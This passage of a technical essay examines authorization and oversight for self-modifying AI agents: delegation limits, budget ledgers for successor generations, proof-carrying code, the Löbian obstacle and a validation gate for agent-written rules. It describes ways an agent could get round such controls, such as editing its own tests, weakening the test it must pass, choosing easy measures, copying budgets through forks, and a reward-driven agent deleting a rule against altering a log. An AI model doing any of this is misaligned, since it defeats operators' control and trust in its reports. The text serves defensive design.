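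The 0 after `can say` forbids the agent to delegate the decision further, while ∞ would allow it without limit. Suppose the agent tries anyway:

```
Agent  says Helper can say0 x can edit Docs
Helper says Second can edit Docs
```

The agent now accepts Second as an editor but the operator does not, because the agent's conclusion depends on another delegation. An operator who wants to allow exactly one more step can nest the phrase:

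```
Operator says Agent can say0 x can say0 y can edit Docs
```

Such limits are easy to get wrong. The agent could delegate a different decision that has the same result:

```
Agent  says x can edit Docs if x is a writer
Agent  says Helper can say0 x is a writer
Helper says Second is a writer
```

Becker and colleagues show that this trick defeats the depth limits in two earlier languages, XrML and Delegation Logic. SecPAL blocks it by also applying the limit to a statement's conditions. Becker and colleagues prove that whatever A accepts from B under `can say0` depends only on statements that B issued. The operator therefore does not accept Second as a writer, because that status comes from Helper.

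The proof covers who issued a statement but not why. If Helper sends the agent a message asking it to add Second, and the agent then issues `Agent says Second can edit Docs` itself, the operator accepts the result.

SecPAL can also restrict who takes part in a delegation chain of any length, or what they may delegate. In one example, every delegator must have an email address at a particular company. In another, a ticket server may grant access for at most eight hours at a time.

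### Attenuation

*DelegateGuard* (2026) expresses attenuation, the rule that a child never receives more authority than its parent holds, as a relation between their grants. The child's purpose must be the same as the parent's or narrower. The kinds of data it may use, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send results to must be subsets of the parent's. Its remaining delegation depth must be strictly smaller than the parent's, so every chain of delegation ends.

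In its example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts may send results to the user or to internal destinations. It can give a formatting agent the right to transform text and send it to the user. If it also tries to grant access to an outside web address, which it cannot use itself, the system refuses the delegation.

The parent should not calculate the child's share. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the infrastructure calculates it by intersecting the parent's scope with the scope of the child's role:

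*S(child) = S(parent) ⊓ S*ᵣₒₗₑ*(child)*

A program can only do this if it can compare scopes and determine, for instance, that reading one customer's file is narrower than reading all of them. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that there is no general ordering of scopes, so each field of application has to define its own.

A parent agent may also misjudge which agents to trust. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) therefore proposes separate permissions that govern which rights an agent may pass on, with an outside verifier to approve transfers when the agent can't assess the recipient. Surapani and colleagues found that several recent proposals agree on attenuation of permissions at each step, but describe this as an intuition shared by a few early sources.

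### What an agent can cause through others

Attenuation limits a sub-agent's rights, but the sub-agent can still cause effects that those rights do not cover. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes what it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice can send Bob messages. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file even though his permissions are unchanged.

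Suppose a release sub-agent may push to the main branch, and the coding agent may not. If the sub-agent pushes whatever the coding agent sends it, the coding agent has authority over the main branch, but its row in the access matrix does not show this.

An operator can bound the authority an agent has through other programs by assuming that every program passes on everything it can. This reliably rules out some effects but shows only that the rest may be possible. Knowing how a particular program behaves gives a tighter bound. For example, if a fixed program does the pushing and accepts only versions that a person has signed, the coding agent can use it only to push those versions. A sub-agent controlled by a language model is much harder to rely on, because a message from another agent may change what it does.

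How a parent hands over work also affects how much authority the child needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

A parent agent can give a sub-agent the open files for its subtask instead of a file name and a broad right to read. The commands `cp` and `cat` differ in the same way. `cp` receives two file names, so it needs access to all of the user's files to open whichever ones the user names. `cat` receives two files that are already open and needs no other access.

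### Revocation

In SecPAL, each statement has an identifier, and its issuer can withdraw it by issuing a revocation. The system removes revoked statements before it answers a request. If the operator withdraws the agent's right to name editors, `Operator says Helper can edit Docs` no longer follows, so Helper loses access. Nobody can revoke a revocation, which avoids circular revocations.

Capabilities are harder to revoke, because they keep working for whoever holds them. Miller and Shapiro describe a solution from 1974, the caretaker. Alice gives Bob access to a small program rather than to Carol directly. The program forwards his messages to Carol, and Alice can later turn it off. A list of everyone with permission to reach Carol will not include Bob, so an investigator who relies on it will miss him.

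Revocation may also arrive late or not at all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervisor agent that stops while the sub-agents it launched keep running with nobody in charge. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends that each delegation record state the longest delay its operator will tolerate before a revocation takes effect. It also recommends that risky rights expire quickly and require an online check.

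A system can restrict a delegation without withdrawing it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the maximum authority a delegation grants from the portion the delegate may currently use, so a security problem in one agent can temporarily restrict the agents below it.

### Rights that run out

Two sub-agents can safely hold the right to read the same file, but if both may spend the last unit of a budget, they can spend two units when only one remains.

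In *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, Bowers, Bauer and colleagues point out that anyone can copy a signed credential, so a client could pay for several jobs with the same funds. To prevent this, they use linear logic, in which an inference uses up its premises. For example, from "I have a ticket" and "a ticket admits me" I can infer that I am admitted, but I no longer have the ticket. In *A Linear Logic of Authorization and Knowledge*, Garg, Bauer and colleagues develop such a logic for security policies.

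A proof checker can detect a credential used twice within one proof, but not one reused across separate proofs. Bowers and colleagues therefore have each credential name a ratifier, a server that counts the credential's uses and must approve each new one.

The same problem arises when a parent divides a budget. If each agent's own usage plus its children's budgets never exceeds its own budget, the whole tree of agents stays within the original amount. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this by induction on the tree. A programming language can help enforce this limit. In *Token Budgets* (2026), the compiler rejects code that copies a budget, and a parent that hands over part of its budget can no longer use that part. But trusted code can create a new budget without drawing on an existing one.

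Even a correctly divided budget can be overspent when messages are lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe two workers that may each make one payment. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the reply is lost, so the controller assumes that A has failed and returns A's unit of budget to the parent. B spends the returned unit, and then A's original payment goes through, so a grant of two payments has produced three. They propose keeping the unit reserved until there is proof of whether A's payment happened.

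### Where a successor differs from a delegate

Like a sub-agent, a new version of an agent receives authority from an existing agent and should receive no more than that agent has. But an agent normally keeps working while a sub-agent does part of its task. When a new version takes over, the old one usually has to stop, because otherwise both could spend the same budget or publish conflicting releases.

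A successor may also be an exact copy. If an agent's identity is a hash of its code and settings, two copies have the same identity, and an old version that someone restores after its authority was withdrawn has the same identity as before. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore distinguishes between an agent's content, the particular generation that runs it, and the share of authority that the generation holds.

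### Two acceptable successors with one budget

Zhu and Wang describe a generation *g*₀ that may spend up to 100 units in total and run in one production slot. It produces two candidates, *g*₁ and *g*₂, which both have harmless code changes and stay within the transition envelope. If the system gives each successor the same grant as *g*₀, the pair can spend 200 units and run in two slots at once. The effect ceiling does not prevent this, because it allows every payment they make.

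A rule that considers only the predecessor's grant and one candidate successor can give out more than the predecessor was granted. It must be able to give *g*₁ the full 100 units, or no successor could take over all of its predecessor's work. When *g*₂ arrives, the predecessor's grant is the same and the candidate is just as acceptable, so the rule gives it 100 units too, for a total of 200. Examining the code more closely would not help, since neither candidate has a fault. Smaller fixed shares only postpone the problem, since at 25 units each, a fifth successor brings the total to 125. A safe rule needs a record of what the other successors hold and what earlier generations have spent.

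Permissions can also combine across successors. If one successor keeps the right to read sensitive data and another keeps the right to send data outside, together they may be able to leak data that neither could leak alone.

### Generations and the ledger

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the record is a ledger that no agent can alter. Each generation has a manifest of hashes or names for eight things, including its code, model, skills, memory policy and enforcement settings. The generation's identity is a hash of its manifest, its parent, the original grant and a sequence number that the ledger never reuses, so two identical copies have different identities.

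The identity also covers the generation's ancestry. If *a*₉ is a mark unique to generation *g*, then

*A*₉ = *A*ₚₐᵣₑₙₜ ∪ {*a*₉}

so *A*₉ contains the marks of *g* and of all its ancestors, along with a mark for the original grant.

For each generation, the ledger stores the effects it may produce, its budget and its number of production slots. Spending creates a permanent entry. At every moment the ledger must satisfy

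*spent by all generations, past and present + remaining budgets of active generations ≤ original grant*

A separate ceiling limits what the whole population may hold at one time, and it still applies if the operator issues a new original grant.

The protocol allows four kinds of change.

Before a successor replaces its predecessor, an outside party approves the successor, and the ledger reserves the predecessor's remaining authority for it. During the reservation, the predecessor cannot start new protected actions. A single indivisible step then stops the predecessor and activates the successor. If the system crashes, it recovers to the state before or after this step, so the two are never active at the same time.

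A **fork** stops the predecessor and activates two or more successors in one step. Their combined budgets may not exceed the predecessor's remaining budget. In the prototype, each kind of effect can also go to at most one successor.

The operator revokes an ancestor by adding its mark to a permanent list. The monitor refuses any generation whose set *A*₉ contains a mark on the list. A descendant that was offline at the time needs no message, because its next request will fail. A revoked descendant's code can return to service only under a new original grant from an independent source, and only when no generation in the population is active.

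Rolling back to old code creates a new generation with a new sequence number. This generation needs new approval, and its authority comes from the generation it replaces. Rollback does not restore the old code's earlier approvals or the budget it already spent.

In this illustration, the ledger follows *g*₀ and its successors through all but a simple replacement:

| Event | Total spent | *g*₀ | *g*₁ | *g*₂ | *g*₃ | Spent + remaining |
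|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator grants 100 units | 0 | 100 | – | – | – | 100 |
| *g*₀ spends 40 | 40 | 60 | – | – | – | 100 |
| *g*₀ forks into *g*₁ and *g*₂ | 40 | stopped | 35 | 25 | – | 100 |
| *g*₁ spends 10 | 50 | stopped | 25 | 25 | – | 100 |
| *g*₁ rolls back to the code of *g*₀, as *g*₃ | 50 | stopped | stopped | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| The operator revokes *g*₁ | 50 | stopped | stopped | 25 | revoked | 75 |

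After the rollback, *g*₃ has the same code as *g*₀ but only 25 units. It loses those units when the operator revokes *g*₁, because it descends from *g*₁. *g*₂ keeps running because it does not descend from *g*₁. If the operator had revoked *g*₀ instead, *g*₂ would have had to stop as well.

### The theorems and their assumptions

Zhu and Wang prove six theorems about the protocol. The sixth, that no candidate can activate itself by its own approval, concerns the evidence for a change. The other five are:

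| Theorem | What it states |
|---|---|
| Population-safe succession | Spending and active budgets stay within the original grant, active authority stays within the population's ceiling, and every effect belongs to exactly one generation that was active when the monitor admitted it. |
| Fork conservation | The successors of a fork together hold no more than their predecessor had left, however many further forks follow. |
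| Revocation closure | Once the ledger records a revocation, no descendant that depends on the revoked mark can obtain a new protected effect. |
| Atomic handoff | A predecessor and its successor can never both use the transferred authority. |
| Rollback | Restored code gets a new identity and cannot use its old approvals or recover spent authority. |

The theorems depend on ten assumptions, which come down to these:

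- mediation is complete, and the monitor consults the current ledger and the list of revocations;
- nobody can forge identities or approvals, and each approval comes from a party independent of the candidate;
- the ledger's entries are permanent and include every parent link;
- each change to the ledger is indivisible, and the ledger accepts a transfer only if the result stays within the limits;
- descriptions of effects include everything the policy needs to know;
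- repeating a request does not produce or charge for a second effect.

The budget part of the first theorem has a short proof. When a generation spends *δ* units, the amount spent rises by *δ* and its remaining budget falls by *δ*, so the sum does not change. A replacement or fork does not change the amount spent and cannot increase the total remaining budget. No other change increases the sum except a new original grant, which has its own limit. The revocation theorem follows directly because every descendant's set *A*₉ contains the revoked mark.

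One assumption requires the ledger to refuse any transfer that breaks the limits, which is already part of the conclusion. The theorems mainly show that a ledger which makes the listed checks leaves no gap between them. The assumption of permanence is also hard to meet in practice, because restoring the ledger from last week's backup would erase the record of this week's spending and let the agents spend the money again.

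The protocol doesn't fully solve the problem of two branches combining their permissions. The ledger can require one generation to hold the whole right to send sensitive data outside. But if *g*₁ passes a secret to *g*₂ in a message, the monitor still needs data labels like Tether's to recognise the secret when *g*₂ sends it.

### The evaluation

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases, having decided in advance that it should allow 14 and refuse 18. In 24 of the cases, a single candidate changes one of six things, such as its model or memory policy, and the change is harmless, reduces the candidate's authority, expands that authority or weakens a control. The other eight cases cover changes in the population, including forks that copy a budget and old versions that return with their former rights.

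The researchers ran each case twice, once with direct commands to the ledger and once with messages through a mailbox. All 64 runs gave the expected answer. The agreement between the two routes shows that the form of a command doesn't affect the decision. Because both routes use the same ledger, it is not independent evidence that the ledger is right.

A separate checking program reconstructed the decisions from the 64 records and accepted all of them. The researchers then made 28 altered records, for example by restoring a revoked descendant, and recalculated the surrounding hashes so each record looked intact. The checker rejected all 28, so it detects these violations from the records' content and not just from broken hashes.

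They also compared the protocol with four simple rules of their own:

| Rule | Cases decided correctly |
|---|---|
| A session keeps its authority while it lasts | 14 of 32 |
| Any change to the agent requires a new grant | 18 of 32 |
| Revoking a delegation also revokes what depends on it | 23 of 32 |
| Each successor must stay below its predecessor's ceiling | 29 of 32 |
| Full protocol | 32 of 32 |

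The rule that checks each successor separately does well because most of the cases involve only one successor. It misses the copied budget and two cases where a successor inherits authority it should not have. How much these misses matter in practice depends on how often agents fork, which the test does not measure.

In another test, the researchers interrupted a replacement at 16 points while it wrote to disk. Twelve runs recovered to the state before the change and four to the state after it, and every run left exactly one generation active.

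The researchers connected the prototype to two public systems. OurArk gives agents versioned bodies and lets them produce descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code and an archive keeps the successful variants. In each case, the prototype activated one successor, accepted an action from it and refused the same kind of action from its predecessor. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wrote the code change themselves and applied it with the system's editing tool, without running its evolution loop. They also replayed the 32 cases around each successor, which repeats the earlier decisions and adds no new instances of self-modification.

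A finite test like this can show that the program gives the intended answers in the cases tried, and it could have exposed a mistake in the design or the code, but it does not give a failure rate for other cases. The proofs cover every sequence of changes in the model, but the prototype implements only part of that model. For instance, it does not verify signatures or the sender of a command. The work is a preprint by two researchers who wrote the cases, the ledger and the checker. Outsiders cannot repeat the test from the public source archive because it does not include the programs.

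### Rules for the coding agent's descendants

R3b and R5 apply only to `agent`, so they cover neither its sub-agents nor a successor that counts as a new subject. The operator can close this gap by extending both rules to `lineage`, which covers the original agent, its sub-agents and all their successors:

```
R3b  forbid lineage write policy
R5   forbid lineage write log
R14  permit agent start(h) subagents
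         when scope(h) ⊆ scope(agent) and depth(h) < depth(agent)
              and budget(h) ≤ budget(agent)
         then subagents := subagents + h
              budget(agent) := budget(agent) − budget(h)
R15  permit monitor succeed(N) generation
         when approved(N)
              and scope(h) ⊆ scope(agent) for every h in N
              and the budgets in N add up to at most budget(agent)
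         then generation := N
```

In the other rules, `agent` now means an active generation. `N` is a set of one or more successors, and making `N` the current generation stops the old one in the same step. Grant G's ceiling must also allow starting sub-agents, or R14 will have no effect. The manifest should cover the agent's instructions and tools, which the prototype's eight fields do not list separately.

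R15 does not specify what happens to a generation's sub-agents when that generation stops. Since R14 has already deducted their budgets, they can finish their work without overspending, but they would report to an agent that no longer runs. The operator can assign them to a successor or stop them.

After a fork, both successors count as `agent`, so R4 requires each to install security updates. If only one has the right to install them, the other has a duty it cannot fulfil, which repeats the original clash over R4. Zhu and Wang's ledger divides rights and budgets but not duties, so when approving the fork, the operator has to state which successor inherits each duty.

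## Requiring proof or test results before a change takes effect

R15 lets the monitor activate a successor once `approved(N)` is true, but the policy does not specify what evidence the approval needs. R2 has a similar gap, because `signed(t)` records that the operator accepted a tool, not that anyone examined it. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula considers signatures a weak basis for trust because even trusted people, or the compilers they write, sometimes make mistakes or act maliciously.

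An operator can require evidence before a change takes effect with a rule of the form "the agent may install this component if someone has shown condition *C*". The operator then has to decide what *C* states, who may supply the evidence, and how the monitor checks it.

### Code that carries its own proof

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced proof-carrying code for operating-system kernels. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has full access to the machine, so running a stranger's code inside it is dangerous. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the supplier of a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. The kernel checks the proof once and can then run the program without further checks.

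In one example, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user process. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes later, a data word. A program may read its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel starts the program with the entry's address in the register *r*₀. Write *rd(a)* if it is safe to read address *a*, and *wr(a)* if it is also safe to write there. Apart from a detail of 64-bit arithmetic, the kernel promises that

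*rd(r₀) ∧ rd(r₀ + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → wr(r₀ + 8))*

The check then works as follows:

1. A program works backwards through the code and collects what each instruction needs. Reading address *a* adds the condition *rd(a)*, writing there adds *wr(a)*, and a branch adds the conditions for both paths.
2. The result is a formula, which states that the kernel's promise implies all the collected conditions.
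3. The supplier proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code.
4. The kernel recalculates the formula from the code it received, and checks that the attached proof establishes it.

The last step removes the need to trust the supplier. If someone alters the code, the formula normally changes and the proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered code is also safe. According to Necula, the party running the code has to trust only the checker and the soundness of its own safety policy. The checker in the 1996 system was about five pages of C.

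Necula and Lee tried the method on four packet filters, which are small programs that decide which network traffic an application receives. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions, and checking a proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. They ran about ten times faster than the usual interpreted filters, which check every memory access as they run. Finding a proof automatically took 5 to 10 seconds, and at first a person sometimes had to supply facts about arithmetic. The filters contained no loops, which need a further statement of what stays true on each pass. Necula and Lee considered automating the proofs one of the most serious obstacles to wide use.

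This division of labour suits the coding agent, which could write a tool and search for the proof while the monitor runs the small checker:

```
R16  permit agent add(t) tools
         when proofChecks(t, repoOnly)
         then tools := tools + t
```

The operator defines `repoOnly`, for instance as "touches only files in the repository and opens no network connection". R16 gives the agent a second way to add tools, without a signature. R16 would need a formal description of the language in which the agent writes its tools, and producing one for a large language such as Python is a substantial project. Amin makes a similar proposal for programs that inspect and modify themselves in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, arguing that if every such modification has to carry a proof, people can prove properties of the whole system even though it changes.

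### What Rice's theorem rules out

No monitor can correctly decide on its own, for every possible tool, whether the tool is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

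No procedure can decide for every tool whether it ever alters the log. For any program *M* that cannot touch the log, we can build a tool that runs *M* and then alters the log. This tool alters the log exactly if *M* eventually stops, so a procedure that could decide this for every tool could also determine whether any such program stops. That is Turing's halting problem, which no procedure can solve.

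The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular tool is safe. For example, a tool with no instruction for writing files never alters the log. Proof-carrying code avoids the theorem by rejecting any code that lacks a valid proof. It therefore rejects some harmless tools, but it accepts no harmful ones if the safety policy is sound. The theorem also does not apply to conditions on a program's text. For example, R12's `restrictsOnly` depends only on which rules an update adds, and a program can always check that.

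In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the result to self-modification and argues that no algorithm can determine from a system's current safety certificate whether the system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The preprint concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

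That conclusion is too strong for a monitor that requires a new proof for each change. Such a monitor does not have to predict whether future changes will be safe, because it can block any change that lacks a proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed system can be verifiable, and counts proof-carrying code among the measures that work by giving something up. Under R16, the agent gives up every tool it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe.

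### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical agent that demands proofs from itself. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows about the environment, and its utility function. A typical utility function is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

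*u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]*

Here *s* is the machine's state, *Env* the state of its environment, *r(t)* the reward at time *t*, and *T* the end of the machine's lifetime. The machine searches for new code together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the present code. When it finds both, it runs the new code, which may replace anything, including the search for proofs.

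Schmidhuber argues that this does not trap the machine in small improvements. If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and may find something better later. The utility of waiting includes that possibility, so a proof that switching now is better also shows that waiting for an alternative is not worthwhile. The result depends on the axioms and the initial search method.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to skip any improvement that it cannot prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. Schmidhuber also notes that in some contrived environments the machine can never prove that any rewrite is useful.

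As a model for a permission, the Gödel machine differs from proof-carrying code in two ways. It requires proof that a change increases utility instead of proof that the change satisfies a fixed safety property, so it would delete a rule against altering the log if it could prove that this increased its expected reward. Its proof checker is also part of the code it may rewrite, while R16 keeps the checker in the monitor.

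A condition about utility must also specify which utility function to use. An agent could replace its goal with one that is trivially easy to meet, and the change would score highly under the new goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

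### Why an agent cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does

Suppose an agent acts only on proof and wants to replace itself with a better version that follows the same rule. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) showed that the seemingly reasonable policy of approving any such successor fails in its most direct formalisation, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

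Let *T* be the formal system in which both versions prove things, and write □φ for "*T* proves φ". The argument goes as follows:

1. The agent takes an action *b* only if *T* proves *safe(b)*, and its successor will follow the same rule.
2. The agent cannot list the successor's future actions and check them one by one. If it could foresee them all, it would have little reason to build a better version.
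3. It can prove that whatever the successor does has a proof of safety, so *does(b) → □safe(b)*.
4. To approve the successor, it needs to prove that whatever the successor does is safe, so *does(b) → safe(b)*.
5. To get from the third step to the fourth by trusting the successor's proofs, it needs *□safe(b) → safe(b)* for every *b*. In words, if *T* proves an action safe, then the action is safe.
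6. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove *□φ → φ* only if *T* already proves φ.

The agent can therefore take the fifth step only for actions that it can already prove safe. This limitation, known as the Löbian obstacle, defeats the purpose of trusting the successor's proofs.

Löb's theorem says that if a system *T* containing arithmetic proves *□φ → φ*, where *□φ* means that *T* proves φ, then *T* proves φ. It follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system containing arithmetic can prove its own consistency. If *T* proves *□φ → φ*, then adding the assumption ¬φ to *T* gives a system that proves ¬□φ, which means that *T* does not prove φ. The enlarged system can therefore also prove that adding ¬φ to *T* causes no contradiction, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is inconsistent, so *T* proves φ.

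The obstacle prevents the agent from approving a successor merely because the successor acts on proofs in *T*. It does not make the agent's proofs unreliable, and the agent could still approve a particular successor by proving something specific about it, for example that it contains no code for writing to the log. A Gödel machine faces the same difficulty in installing a new proof search that will carry out further rewrites. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, describes the general goal as making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even if they are far more intelligent.

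### Ways round the obstacle

**A stronger system for the parent.** Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with the added assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true. An agent that reasons in *T*₁ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₀. But that successor cannot approve another one that uses *T*₀, so the next must use a weaker system. Adding such an assumption ten times gives *T*₁₀, and an agent that starts with *T*₁₀ can approve a chain of ten successors. Each can prove less than the one before, even though the changes are meant to improve the agent.

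The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* considers a program *X* that may hand over to a successor *Y* only if there is a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that *Y* cannot lose in fewer steps than *X*, not that *Y* will never lose. Suppose *X* hands over in its first step and *Y* would lose after *n* steps. *X* would then lose after *n* + 1 steps, so *Y* would lose sooner than *X*, which contradicts the proof. If *X* hands over, therefore, neither program can ever lose. *X* can also accept a copy of itself, because *X* trivially does not lose sooner than itself, and no step requires *X* to prove its own logic correct.

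The designer still has to assume that arithmetic proves only true statements for the guarantee to hold. The post covers a simple setting with a clear definition of losing and leaves open how far the idea generalises.

According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, but he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents give up certainty. If an agent is 99% confident in each of 100 successors and its errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of being right about all of them.

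If a monitor outside the agent checks every proof, the agent no longer has to prove its successor's logic correct. The operator decides to trust *T*, and the same monitor checks both the agent's proofs and its successor's. The agent then can't move to a stronger logic on its own, so a person has to decide whether to extend the monitor's axioms. This restriction matters little for the coding agent, since R15 already prevents it from approving its successors.

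### Replacing proof with benchmark results

Today's coding agents do not act on proofs, and nobody has a set of axioms that predicts how a language model will respond to a new prompt. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) therefore keeps an agent that rewrites its own code but replaces the proof with test results. In each round, the system selects parents from its archive of coding agents, each parent produces a modified version of itself, and benchmark tests measure how well the new agents program. The archive preserves several lines of development, so the search does not depend on one agent improving at every step.

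A test result is easier to obtain than a proof but establishes less. A benchmark score covers one version of an agent on one set of tasks, whereas the Gödel machine's condition covers the machine's whole remaining life, including all later rewrites. A version with a mediocre score might still have excellent descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that tries to address this limitation by guiding its search with a measure of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and its descendants.

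The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could edit their own code but not the process that maintained the archive and chose the parents. The paper leaves an editable version of that process to future work. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, have made the modification procedure editable. This is worse for an operator who wants a dependable condition *C*, because an agent that can rewrite how it improves itself may also be able to weaken the test it has to pass.

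### The Self-Healing Harness

A change that improves a benchmark score can still cause damage elsewhere. In the September 2026 preprint *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues test for such damage before a change becomes permanent. Their agent writes behavioural rules for itself in plain language, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action". The model's parameters stay fixed, and a gate that the agent cannot edit determines which rules remain after the trial.

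The system runs in four stages:

- **Detect.** After each turn, an evaluation service scores the agent's work between 0 and 1 on measures such as task completion. A problem registers if the best score stays below 0.5 with no real gain for ten turns, or if a score falls more than 0.15 below its best.
- **Notice.** The harness records the problem in a workspace outside the conversation. If a second check also finds a failure, the harness saves the session as a case for replay.
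- **Heal.** The agent reads the notice, inspects what went wrong and writes a candidate rule.
- **Validate.** The gate replays up to three failed cases and up to two protected cases with the new rule in force. A protected case is a saved session that scored well on at least some measures.

Write Δⱼ(*i*) for the change in measure *j* on case *i*, and *t* for the measure that the rule should improve. The gate keeps the rule if

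Δₜ(*i*) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failed case *i*, and

Δⱼ(*i*) > −0.05 for every replayed case *i* and every measure *j*.

A large improvement cannot compensate for a drop of 0.05 or more on any other measure. When replay is impossible, the gate runs a forward trial over the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the original problem stops or becomes rare enough. This trial has no protected cases, so it cannot detect damage elsewhere. A separate guard replays the saved cases with all accepted rules together.

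Tayebati and colleagues tested the system with two OpenAI models (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and the older Claude Haiku 4.5). The tasks came from three benchmarks, one of which has two parts. Each model attempted each task four times with the harness and four times without it, which gave 16 pairs of runs. The counts below combine the four models:

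| Benchmark | Tasks | Rules proposed | Rules kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 168 | 594 | 230 | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 10 | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| τ²-bench, airline customer service | 50 | 422 | 211 | 50% |
| τ²-bench, retail customer service | 114 | 1,220 | 733 | 60% |
| Total | 342 | 2,306 | 1,244 | 54% |

The gate rejected 1,062 rules, or 46%. Replay decided 383 of these rejections. In 172 of them, the rule had not improved the original problem. In the other 211, or 55%, the rule had improved it but made something else worse. A gate that checked only whether the original problem had improved would have kept all 211. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible, the gate used its fallback and rejected nothing.

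The benefit for the agent's work is less certain. The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. The larger of those two gains was for GPT-5.6 Terra on AppWorld, where the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The researchers did not test a version that accepts every rule immediately and relies on the later guard, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gate. The harness also raised total spending to 1.72 times the baseline, and runs took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

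Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the harness's advantage fell steadily from +0.017 in the first quarter of the run to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Either the rules conflicted or their growing number distracted the model, but the data do not show which. The guard did not detect the decline, perhaps because it checks for a drop of at least 0.05 on a single saved case, and this decline was smaller and spread over many tasks.

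### Evidence that the agent does not control

A proof can come from anyone, including the agent that wants to make the change, because the monitor recalculates what the proof has to establish. A test result describes what happened in a run, so whoever controls the test cases, the scoring program, the pass mark or the record of results can control the outcome. The coding agent can edit the repository's own tests, so they are no use as condition *C*.

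The generation ledger's ban on self-approval likewise depends on an independent approver, and a separate identity is not enough to make one independent. A second generation that runs the same model has its own ledger entry but may make the same mistakes as the first.

Logic gives a further reason to disregard self-certification. A consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, while an inconsistent one can prove any statement, so a system's proof of its own consistency is evidence that the system is inconsistent.

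Tayebati and colleagues put the evaluator, the gate, the saved cases and the record of decisions beyond the agent's reach, but the agent can still influence the outcome. Without a direct measure of success, the gate tests for improvement on whichever measure the rule names, so whoever writes a rule can choose an easy one. The agent can also inspect the sessions that went wrong, and might write a rule that fits only those sessions. The design assumes that the agent is not trying to deceive anyone. Command records were falsified in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, so operators should not rely on that assumption for changes that could do serious damage.

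Independent evaluators make mistakes too. During development, the models that judged the agent's work sometimes marked it down for using the harness's own read-only tools. The researchers found this complaint in 14% of the judges' explanations they sampled, and in 0.17% after they changed the judges' instructions.

### What proof and testing leave uncovered

| | Proof | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| What the condition can state | a property that someone can define exactly | anything that someone can score |
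| Situations covered | every one that the formal model describes | the ones that someone ran |
| Who may supply the evidence | anyone | a party that the agent does not control |
| Usual mistake | refuses a harmless change for lack of a proof | accepts a harmful change that the cases miss |
| What stays uncovered | effects outside the property, and differences between the model and the real machine | rare failures, unmeasured harms, and combinations of changes |

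A tool could satisfy `repoOnly` and still fill the repository with bad code, because the property does not cover code quality. Necula and Lee modelled only part of a real processor and left out details such as timing, so a proof about their model does not rule out an attack that uses timing.

Testing is weakest against rare and serious failures. The formula that Zhou used for replaying model calls gives an idea of the scale. If five randomly chosen sessions show no harm, then at 95% confidence the operator can rule out only harm rates above

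1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

Even this bound is optimistic, because the gate's sessions are not a random sample and its replays can vary between runs. The gate would be a poor way to establish that a change never leads the agent to alter the log.

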